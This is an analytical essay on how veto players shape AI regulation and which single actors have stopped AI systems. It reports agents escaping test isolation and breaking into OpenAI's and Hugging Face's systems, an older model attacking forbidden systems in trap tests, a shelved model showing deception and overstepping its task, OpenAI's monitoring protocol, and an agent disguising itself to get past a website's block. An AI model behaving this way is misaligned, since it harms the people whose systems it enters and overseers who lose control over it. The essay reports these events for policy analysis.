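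A layer must also see the action in time to stop it. A certificate's dates show how long it lasts, and a browser can check them before loading the page. Issuers also record their certificates in public logs, so others can find breaches. After the limit took effect, Sleevi reported in *GoDaddy* that GoDaddy, a large issuer, had issued certificates that lasted longer than it allowed. Aviation authorities could see every MAX in the air but not the flaw in its software, and they recognised the danger too late to prevent the second crash. An agent may finish thousands of transactions before anyone reads a record of them. A layer that learns of the harm only from that record can't undo it, though it can prevent a repetition.

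Finally, the layer has to be able to withstand the consequences of refusing. Most of the authorities that closed their airspace on March 12 had few MAX aircraft registered in their countries, and airlines could use other planes. A grounding had more serious consequences for the FAA because it oversaw both Boeing and some of the aircraft's largest customers. But the consequences alone don't explain who acted first, since China had more of the aircraft than the United States and grounded them two days earlier.

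An issuer that refused to sell long certificates would lose customers who had said they wanted them. Apple sold no certificates, and its main risk was that Safari users would see error messages and blame the browser. Apple reduced this risk by giving issuers six months' notice and applying the limit only to new certificates, as Infosecurity Magazine's *TLS Certificates Now Have 398 Day Lifespans* reported. A certificate issued on the last day under the old rule could therefore remain valid until December 2022.

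## Have governments managed to add limits on AI?

A law needs the consent of several bodies that may disagree, so a legislature can't act alone as Apple did. Governments have still passed several AI laws since 2024. Most require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and very few restrict what an AI system may do.

| Measure | Whose consent it needed | What applied without agreement | Outcome | Time |
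|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Both chambers and the governor | No state rule | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 | 8 months from introduction to veto |
| California SB 53 | Both chambers and the governor | No state rule | In force since January 2026 | 12 months from introduction |
| New York RAISE Act | Both chambers and the governor | No state rule | Takes effect in January 2027 | 22 months from introduction |
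| Illinois SB 315 | Both chambers and the governor | No state rule | Takes effect in January 2027 | 7 months from final passage |
| Federal moratorium on state AI laws | House, Senate and President | States stay free to regulate | Senate removed it in July 2025 | 6 weeks from the House vote |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | House, Senate and President | States stay free to regulate | Not passed | Before Congress since July 2026 |
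| EU postponement of high-risk duties | European Parliament and Council | Duties start on August 2, 2026 | In force since July 27, 2026 | 8 months from proposal |
| EU ban on "nudifier" systems | European Parliament and Council | No specific EU ban | Applies from December 2, 2026 | 12 months from the proposal it joined |

### What three states passed

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. The Senate passed the final version 30 to 9 and the Assembly passed it 48 to 16, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. An override would have required the votes of 54 of the Assembly's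 80 members, and the Legislature has not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether anyone used them for something risky. He asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended publishing safety information, protecting whistleblowers and creating a system for reporting incidents. Wiener included much of this in SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto. Large developers in California must now publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days.

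The spatial model describes this sequence well. If having no state rule is at 0 and the governor's ideal is at 2, he will sign any bill between 0 and 4. A bill at 6 therefore fails and a bill at 3 passes, even if most legislators prefer 6. Ganghof's warning about inferring a player's wishes from the outcome matters less here, because Newsom had explained his objection and commissioned the advice before SB 53 took its final form. His veto delayed California's first rule by about a year, and legislators never revived the proposed ban on releasing very dangerous models.

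New York followed a similar path without a veto. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments dropped the ban, cut the largest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and brought the text close to California's. Developers will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for developers.

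Illinois went slightly further in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits start in 2028.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, compared several state bills up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026). It concluded that the most restrictive bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Tsebelis would expect small steps when the most reluctant veto player is close to the status quo. But the reason may simply be that the leading developers had already promised to publish safety frameworks, so a law requiring this changed little for them and gave them less reason to fight it.

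None of the three laws limits how much an agent may do without supervision. An agent that could lawfully pay a bill in California before SB 53 can still do so.

### Attempts to override the states

Congress can override state law (preemption). If Congress does nothing, states can still regulate, so the side that wants fewer state rules has to assemble the votes. Vetoes in Washington have therefore protected the limits that states adopted.

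In May 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A budget bill of this kind needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so a filibuster could not have blocked it. But on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because some of the moratorium's supporters, including Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it after a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed.

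President Trump then turned to an executive order, which needed no vote. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and other agencies to look for federal money they could withhold from states with burdensome ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and a year later SB 53 is still in force.

Blackburn, who had led the opposition to the moratorium, wrote her own draft in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the draft would override at least some state AI laws but preserve some state consumer protection powers. Her change of side suggests that she had no fixed objection to preemption and opposed the moratorium because of what it offered in exchange.

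The most detailed proposal was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on June 4, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, although they could still regulate how people use and deploy them.

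The draft's effect on the laws in California, New York and Illinois was unclear. Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" them and leave state attorneys general to enforce the national version, but Roll Call found no distinction in the text between federalizing a law and preempting it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, however, reported that the draft would not override the state laws.

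Safety groups disliked accepting preemption of state laws in return for federal duties, even when they liked the duties. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good unless Congress changed it.

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It kept the requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports. It also added an emergency power for a cabinet secretary to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, until the risk had passed (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million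 per violation per day.

The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that preemption now covers three specific functions, whereas the June draft covered development in general. Nat Purser, policy director at the auditing institute AVERI, had criticised the June draft but called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far, according to Capitol Releases.

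The FRONTIER Act would also remove some federal vetoes over actions. Any federal body could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency power, so if the secretary hesitated, no other department could step in on that ground. An order like the one the Commerce Department gave Anthropic in June under export-control law might become harder to defend if a court decided that the real reason for it was catastrophic risk.

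In September 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senators Cruz, John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The draft would require developers of the most capable models to design them to prevent catastrophes, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. Plans in the House in November would instead keep the states' stricter laws.

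Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026, but they show how far the players have moved. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them, whereas every major proposal since June 2026 has included federal duties for developers. Bullock traces the shift to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and described what it could do in cyberattacks. White House officials who had dismissed such dangers for months then began to take them seriously. This shock moved one of the most reluctant veto players, which can widen a winset, but eight months later it had not produced a federal statute.

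### Floors and ceilings

A federal rule can bind the states as a floor or as a ceiling. Suppose California wants a rule at 7 on the scale of strictness, Texas wants one at 2, and Congress sets a national standard of 4. If the standard is only a floor, Texas has to move up to 4 and California may keep its 7. If it is also a ceiling, both states end up at 4. The moratorium proposed in 2025 was a ceiling with no floor, so it would have put both states at 0.

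In *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007), the legal scholar William Buzbee argued that Congress and federal agencies should be much warier of ceilings than of floors. A floor lets other institutions add protection if the federal rule proves too weak, while a ceiling makes one federal decision final, even if it is wrong or becomes wrong as circumstances change.

His argument is stronger when the federal rule is hard to amend. Suppose agents become more dangerous, and California now wants 8 and Texas wants 6. Both can act immediately if the federal rule is a floor, but if it is a ceiling, they stay at 4 until the House, the Senate and the President all agree on something stricter. A ceiling thus gives several veto players control over a limit that one state could have tightened alone. If Congress then fails to agree, both of the dangers Scharpf described arise together.

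Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, made the same complaint about the June draft. Roll Call quotes him as saying that the draft takes the present floor for state AI laws and "turns it into a federal ceiling". He pointed out that state legislators had acted on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. The record since 2024 supports him, because the only American laws that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks are state laws.

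Supporters of a single national rule have a serious answer. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a state that regulates training regulates everyone, including people who cannot vote there. For rules of this kind, the states are like layers that must all approve. If each of 50 states had a 1% chance of passing a requirement that did serious harm, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so is

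1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 39%.

The national government also knows more about some of the dangers, since it has the intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories. Small companies can't easily follow fifty sets of rules. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, his colleague Scott Peters praised the FRONTIER Act for uniform standards in place of a patchwork.

State laws on frontier models have not so far become the patchwork that was feared, because New York moved its law towards California's, and Illinois mostly added audits to a similar set of duties. When legislatures copy one another, they are less likely to each make different mistakes, but they may all miss the same problem.

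An essay in Lawfare proposes that rules about how companies develop models be national, because their effects reach every state, and that rules about use stay local. A school district's policy on when teachers may use AI, for instance, affects nobody outside the district. Many limits on agents would count as rules about use. A state could require a person's approval before an agent moves a customer's money, and the developer would not have to retrain the model. The June draft made roughly this division, so it would have left states more room to limit agents than the word "preemption" suggests.

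The division works less well for dangers that arise in development and appear in use. If a model tends to break out of the systems where its developer tests it, a rule about use comes too late. For those dangers, Congress has to choose between a floor and a ceiling, and the case for a floor seems better as long as Congress takes years to amend its laws. A ceiling that expires is less risky than a permanent one. Under the June draft, the states would have regained their powers after three years unless the House, the Senate and the President all agreed to extend the ceiling. Three years is a long time for this technology, but supporters of the ceiling would have had to find the votes again to keep it.

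### How Europe postponed its high-risk duties

In the American cases, the lack of agreement left a permissive federal default in place. In the European Union, new limits would take effect unless lawmakers agreed to change them. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems were to start automatically on August 2, 2026. These duties covered AI used for purposes such as hiring, credit and law enforcement, including agents that do such work. Systems built into products such as medical devices had until August 2027.

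Postponing the August deadline required a new law, which the Commission had to propose and both the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers had to adopt. The lawyer Barbara Angene explained a month before the deadline that the original duties would apply as written if the law was not adopted in time (Angene (2026), in *The Digital AI Omnibus*). In Tsebelis's theory, a single veto player that preferred the August date could have kept it by doing nothing.

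No veto player preferred the August date, mainly because the preparations were late. Companies were supposed to be able to prove compliance by following technical standards, which the Commission had ordered in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Many member countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that were to supervise the rules. The standards bodies and national authorities had no veto over the law, but their delays made the August date unattractive to the institutions that had one.

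On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed a delay that would tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. techUK's *EU AI Omnibus deal reached* reports that Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates and agreed on them before they began negotiating with each other. Parliament adopted its position in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

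The duties will start on fixed dates even if the standards are late, unless Parliament and the Council pass another law. Under a conditional start, any further delay in the standards could have postponed the duties for a while without a vote.

The talks nearly failed over a separate dispute about AI in products such as toys and medical devices. Parliament wanted this AI to fall mainly under the safety laws for those products, with the AI Act playing a secondary role. The Council refused. *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (Bracy, 2026) reports that negotiators met on April 28 and gave up early the next morning, after 12 hours. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and large manufacturers supported looser rules for industrial AI. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator for Parliament, feared that moving all the product laws would split the Act into twelve separate systems.

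Reactions to the breakdown show that no side wanted the August duties to apply by default. Even Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who opposed the change for products, complained that conscientious European companies now faced "regulatory chaos". A Council official and the centre-right negotiator also wanted a deal. The August rule therefore lay outside the Pareto set, because all the players whose consent was necessary preferred a later date. They disagreed only about what else the law should contain.

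They reached a provisional agreement on May 7, nine days after the failed session began. The agreement exempted only machinery from direct application of the AI Act, and let the Commission limit duties that overlap with other product laws. Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)). The Council approved it on June 29 (EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The institutions had separated the measure from a larger package of digital laws to pass it in time, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The measure entered into force on July 27, six days before the duties would have started.

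The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves the date for the first group of systems back 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the date for AI built into products back 12 months, to August 2, 2028.

The reversion rule had less effect than Scharpf's account of farm policy might suggest. It forced the side that wanted a delay to assemble the votes and put pressure on Parliament to give up most of its demands about products, but it did not preserve the duties. A strict default protects a limit only while at least one veto player still wants it, and a limit that nobody has prepared to enforce can lose all its support. An approaching deadline pushed governments into accepting milk quotas in 1984, but in 2026 a deadline pushed them into relaxing a rule, because this time they all disliked what would happen if they did nothing.

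The delay also gives companies up to 16 more months to bring high-risk systems to market that may escape the new requirements. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the starting date may keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The American chemicals law of 1976 gave existing substances a similar advantage. The exemption may matter less for AI agents than for lifts or hospital scanners, because developers update agents so often that many will probably change significantly within a year or two.

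Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and complains that Brussels only gave itself more time. White & Case agree that the postponement hardly reduces the work companies will have to do. This should reassure those who want the duties, which remain law and will start in December 2027 unless Parliament and the Council agree to change the date again. But the standards bodies had published only one of the standards by October 2026. If the rest are still missing a year from now, Parliament and the Council will have the same reason to postpone the duties again.

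The law that loosened these duties also added a ban. From December 2, 2026, nobody may sell or use AI systems in the EU to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this, as well as general systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to a scandal around the start of 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people.

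About eleven months passed between the scandal and an enforceable limit, in a system with many veto players. The ban had two advantages that most limits on agents would lack: hardly anyone was willing to defend the activity, and Parliament could attach the ban to a law that the other institutions urgently needed before August. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's negotiators, called the ban a key part of its mandate, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. A proposal without a deadline would probably have taken longer. The AI Act itself took more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force.

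### Do courts and agencies act when legislatures are stuck?

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported that month. The suit may be a test of Tsebelis's prediction that deadlock gives judges and officials more freedom. California filed it four months after the attack, which is less time than any of the state laws took to go from introduction to taking effect.

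This seems at first to be what the theory predicts. Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, and a state official asked a court to decide what safeguards a developer owes the public. If the court finds that OpenAI should have contained its agents better, other developers will have to consider that standard, and a divided federal government would struggle to overturn it.

Deadlock is a weaker explanation for the suit when we look at California itself. The state's legislature had passed SB 53 a year earlier, and it could answer an unwelcome judgment with a new statute if the governor agreed. State attorneys general also sue companies after notorious harms in fields where legislatures are active, so the attack alone may explain the suit. A single case can't separate the two explanations. That would require comparing how readily officials sue or give orders after similar incidents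 in places with few veto players and in places with many.

Federal agencies provide somewhat better evidence. The Commerce Department issued its order to Anthropic while Congress could not agree on an AI law. The President's orders on state laws and on voluntary reviews of new models also covered matters that Congress might have legislated on. But the President is himself a veto player over statutes. When agencies under his control act, he is partly choosing to avoid Congress, which is different from officials escaping the control of a divided government.

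Legislatures sometimes choose to give officials discretion, as the EU did in the law that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where other product laws already give enough protection to make duties under the AI Act unnecessary. The same law gives the Commission's AI Office wider powers of supervision. Officials will decide a good deal about how strict the Act is in practice, even though Parliament and the Council had just shown that they could agree.

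When Congress has difficulty overruling courts, they have more freedom to remove limits as well as add them. Judges in that position overturned the American bans on asbestos and methylene chloride. California's suit had produced no judgment by early December 2026, so it had added no binding limit. A court could still dismiss it, the parties could settle, or Congress could pass a law restricting what states may demand of developers.

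### Treaties

International agreements need the most consent, because no state is bound by a treaty it has not joined. In negotiations by consensus, one government can block a text. Many countries also have domestic veto players. The US president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present approve, a higher threshold than for ending a filibuster.

The first binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe has 46 member countries and is separate from the EU. The United States, Canada and Japan also took part in the negotiations. To keep every country's support, the negotiators left out national defence and let each country choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other measures. The treaty commits its members to protect human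 rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it contains no specific limit on what an agent may do. This is roughly what the spatial model predicts for a text that had to suit the most reluctant participant.

Some governments have refused to sign even nonbinding agreements on AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined.

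Talks on autonomous weapons show how much the voting rule matters. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The talks take place under a convention whose members decide by consensus, and they produced no treaty in their first ten years. In December 2024, the United Nations General Assembly, which decides by vote, passed a resolution by 166 to 3 calling for further consultations on such weapons. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it but could not stop it. However, the resolution is not binding, and Russia alone could still hold up a text in Geneva by objecting.

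When a treaty fails, each country at least keeps its own powers and so avoids the second of Scharpf's dangers. It can forbid companies to sell or use an agent on its territory, much as aviation authorities closed their airspace to the 737 MAX, but it cannot stop a developer in another country from training the agent's underlying model or publishing it for anyone to download.

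## Have single layers stopped AI models or agents?

Since 2023, developers, regulators and website companies have each stopped AI systems on their own authority, usually acting within days or weeks. The stops differed much more in how long they lasted and how easily others could get around them.

| Who acted | What they stopped | How fast | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority, March 2023 | ChatGPT in Italy | 11 days after a data leak | For four weeks, until OpenAI made changes |
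| Cloudflare, July 2025 | AI crawlers, by default, on new customers' websites | At once | Mainly against crawlers that identify themselves |
| Amazon, from August 2025 | Perplexity's shopping agent | At once by technical means, seven months by court order | No |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, January 2026 | The chatbot Grok | About two weeks after the scandal began | For one to three weeks, until the company promised changes |
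| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some training of its newest models | Within weeks of a break-in by its agents | For two weeks, and longer for the largest training run |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Before the planned launch | Yes, but a successor came out 50 days later |

### OpenAI stops its own models

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The incident shows that several safeguards can fail together. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let each kind of work resume only after checking it, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical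 capabilities* (2026).

On August 7, OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. It concluded that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, committed the company to pausing development at that point while it worked out better safeguards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

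For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results, on the models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned run until August 28. On September 3, less than four weeks after the August 7 finding, it released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)).

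OpenAI used the time to isolate risky work from the internet and to monitor more of its training. It also turned the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the July break-in into a trap to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the forbidden systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the older model.

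These figures suggest that Astra was safer than its predecessor, but they can't show how much the pause contributed. Astra was a different model, and it also benefited from alignment work that had begun long before August. OpenAI had set the threshold, chosen the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

The next stop concerned a model's behaviour more than its abilities. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, until its researchers raised concerns during internal testing (CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026)). Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model showed high levels of deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. On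 September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release the model.

No regulator had to agree, and customers never received GPT-6.1. The refusal was also less disruptive than it might have been. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before (Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so it already had new products to sell. On November 17 it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work at less than a third of the cost (Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Customers therefore got an improved model between two and seven weeks later than OpenAI had planned.

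Refusing to release a model does not stop its developer from running it, and the July break-in happened during internal testing. OpenAI's new monitoring rules matter more for that danger than its decisions about releases. Automated detectors monitor the model as it works and pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security violation and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

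This is a small prohibitive default, because work stops when nobody can decide whether it is safe. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. An hour is still a long time for an agent that can act many times a minute. A similar monitor automatically stops suspicious tasks run by Astra customers. OpenAI warns that this monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

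### A limit that one company can remove

Anthropic had once made a promise much like the one OpenAI kept in August. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

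Anthropic could loosen its rules alone because it was the only veto player over its own policy. OpenAI also needed no one else's consent when it tightened its requirements within weeks of the July break-in and said that it would rewrite its framework (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). Its framework of April 2025 had allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

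California's SB 53 lightly restrains such changes. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Outsiders can then see and criticise a weaker promise, but they cannot veto it.

Anthropic gave up its promise, but it can still pause training or refuse to release a model. A rival deciding whether to slow down, or a legislature deciding whether it needs a law, now has less reason to assume that Anthropic will stop at a known point.

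OpenAI's pause six months later, in August 2026, shows that a company will sometimes keep such a promise despite the disruption. OpenAI reported expensive engineering work and delays to its research, but most of the affected training resumed after two weeks. Anthropic's argument is about a long pause during which competitors catch up, and OpenAI's short pause is weak evidence on whether any developer would accept that.

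### Regulators with powers they already had

Regulators can stop a system against its developer's wishes, and some have done so without any law on AI. On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. On March 31, Italy's data protection authority announced an order for OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italians' personal data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data for training and did not check users' ages. It relied on the EU's general privacy law, which had applied since 2018.

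OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on April 28, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. One national authority had obtained these changes from a foreign company in four weeks, and some of them also benefited users elsewhere in Europe. Other European authorities opened inquiries or joined a task force, but ChatGPT stayed available in their countries, whereas the grounding of the 737 MAX had spread from country to country.

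People also got around Italy's ban on ChatGPT. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians increased their use of tools for evading internet blocks. The recovery may partly reflect developers going back to older ways of working, but the study suggests that the people who most wanted ChatGPT soon found a way to reach it.

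The Grok scandal led to the EU's ban on "nudifier" systems, which took about eleven months. Three South-East Asian countries acted faster, using existing powers over online content. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, about two weeks after the scandal began. Malaysia followed a day later, having already sent the company two notices that month, and the Philippines followed within the week.

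xAI began to give way before the first block. On January 9 it restricted image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers. On January 14 it announced that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, and that it would block such images in places where they were illegal. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access later that month. Indonesia did so on February 1, on condition that it could reimpose the block if violations continued.

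It is hard to know how much the three blocks contributed, because British regulators and California's attorney general opened investigations in the same week, and xAI had more to lose in those markets. The blocks were also easy to avoid with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing such images, but the chatbot still made them on request, even when told that the people shown had not consented.

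In both episodes, the regulator could stop the service quickly because it did not have to set a permanent rule first. It could demand changes and decide later whether they were enough. But the regulators lost most of their leverage when access returned, before anyone knew how well the changes worked.

### Websites that refuse AI agents

A website that forbids agents in its terms still has to enforce the ban. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet whose agent can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its store. In a lawsuit filed in November 2025, Amazon said that Comet had presented itself as an ordinary Google Chrome browser. Amazon also said that when it introduced a technical barrier in August 2025, Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it.

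Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer, and accused Amazon of bullying a smaller rival. On March 9, 2026, a federal judge found that Comet probably entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of the password-protected parts of the store. An appeals court suspended the order about a week later, and Comet could still shop there seven months after Amazon put up its barrier.

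Amazon also had commercial reasons to act, since it offers its own shopping assistants and earns money from advertisements that an agent may ignore. A platform's veto can protect customers from an agent that makes mistakes with their money, but it can also protect the platform from competition. Anyone who counts platforms as a layer of safety oversight should expect them to block some harmless agents and admit some dangerous ones that bring in business.

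Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects about a fifth of all websites, changed a default instead of fighting one agent. Crawlers are programs that collect pages automatically, and AI companies use them to gather training data and answer questions. Until July 2025, Cloudflare let AI crawlers in unless a website's owner objected. It then began blocking them on new customers' sites unless the owner chose to admit them. Cloudflare made this change alone, with no vote and little delay. It mainly wanted publishers to be paid for their work, so this is evidence about how quickly a default can change, not about safety.

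Cloudflare's share of the web is close to Safari's share of browsers, but it gives Cloudflare much less power, because a crawler it blocks can still collect pages from the other four-fifths of the web. Some crawlers are also hard for site owners to block. Google, for example, uses the same crawler for search and for the AI features in its results, so a site that blocks it also disappears from Google's search results.

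The weak point is again recognizing whose software is visiting. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers that looked like a person's Chrome browser to collect pages from sites that had refused its crawlers. Perplexity denied this and said Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another company's. Their disagreement over whose software had visited a website shows that a ban may achieve little when the software's operator chooses how it is identified.

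### Agents that can return under another name

Reid and colleagues include standards for identifying agents among the missing infrastructure on which other controls depend. They also note that some systems still assume a human is on the other side of an interaction, and that this assumption is becoming less reliable. For instance, a shop that limits each customer to two concert tickets relies on customers being people, who can't easily make copies of themselves.

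Without a dependable way to identify agents, a refusal applies only to an account, an internet address or a name, and an agent's operator may be able to change all three. Reputation is also weak without dependable identity. A marketplace can record that an agent cheated its trading partners, but this deters the operator only if the agent can't return with a clean record. Refusing every agent without a record would exclude honest newcomers as well as returning offenders.

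A company can identify all the agents it runs, and a group of companies can agree on a register and expel members who ignore it. On the open internet, identifying agents would require public infrastructure that no single organisation can build. A single layer's ability to stop an agent there therefore depends on a shared standard, and adopting one may require the kind of agreement that acting alone is supposed to avoid.

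### When refusing only delays a capability

When one developer refuses, another may build something similar. This bypass lasts longest if the other developer releases an open-weight model, which means publishing the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model. The developer can't recall the copies, and users can often remove the safeguards with a little more training.

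In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The order could affect DeepSeek's app and website, but not the copies of the company's main model that people had already downloaded and were running on their own machines.

How long a refusal delays a capability depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Suppose a developer shelves a model that is two months ahead of anything on the market. If open-weight developers stay three months behind the market and everyone keeps the same pace, people will be able to download an equally capable model about five months later. A competitor with a closed model will probably release one sooner. The delay could also be longer, because some developers train their models on the output of stronger ones, which they can't do with a model that nobody outside its company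 can use.

The lag may also vary by danger. An open-weight model may match a closed one at ordinary programming but be much worse at breaking into well-protected systems, or the reverse.

A delay of a few months is useful if others can reduce the danger in that time; otherwise it only postpones the harm. In cybersecurity, a delay can be valuable because defenders can repair flaws before attackers have tools to find them. During OpenAI's tests, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in widely used browser software, and OpenAI began reporting them to its maintainers. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window" that may soon close.

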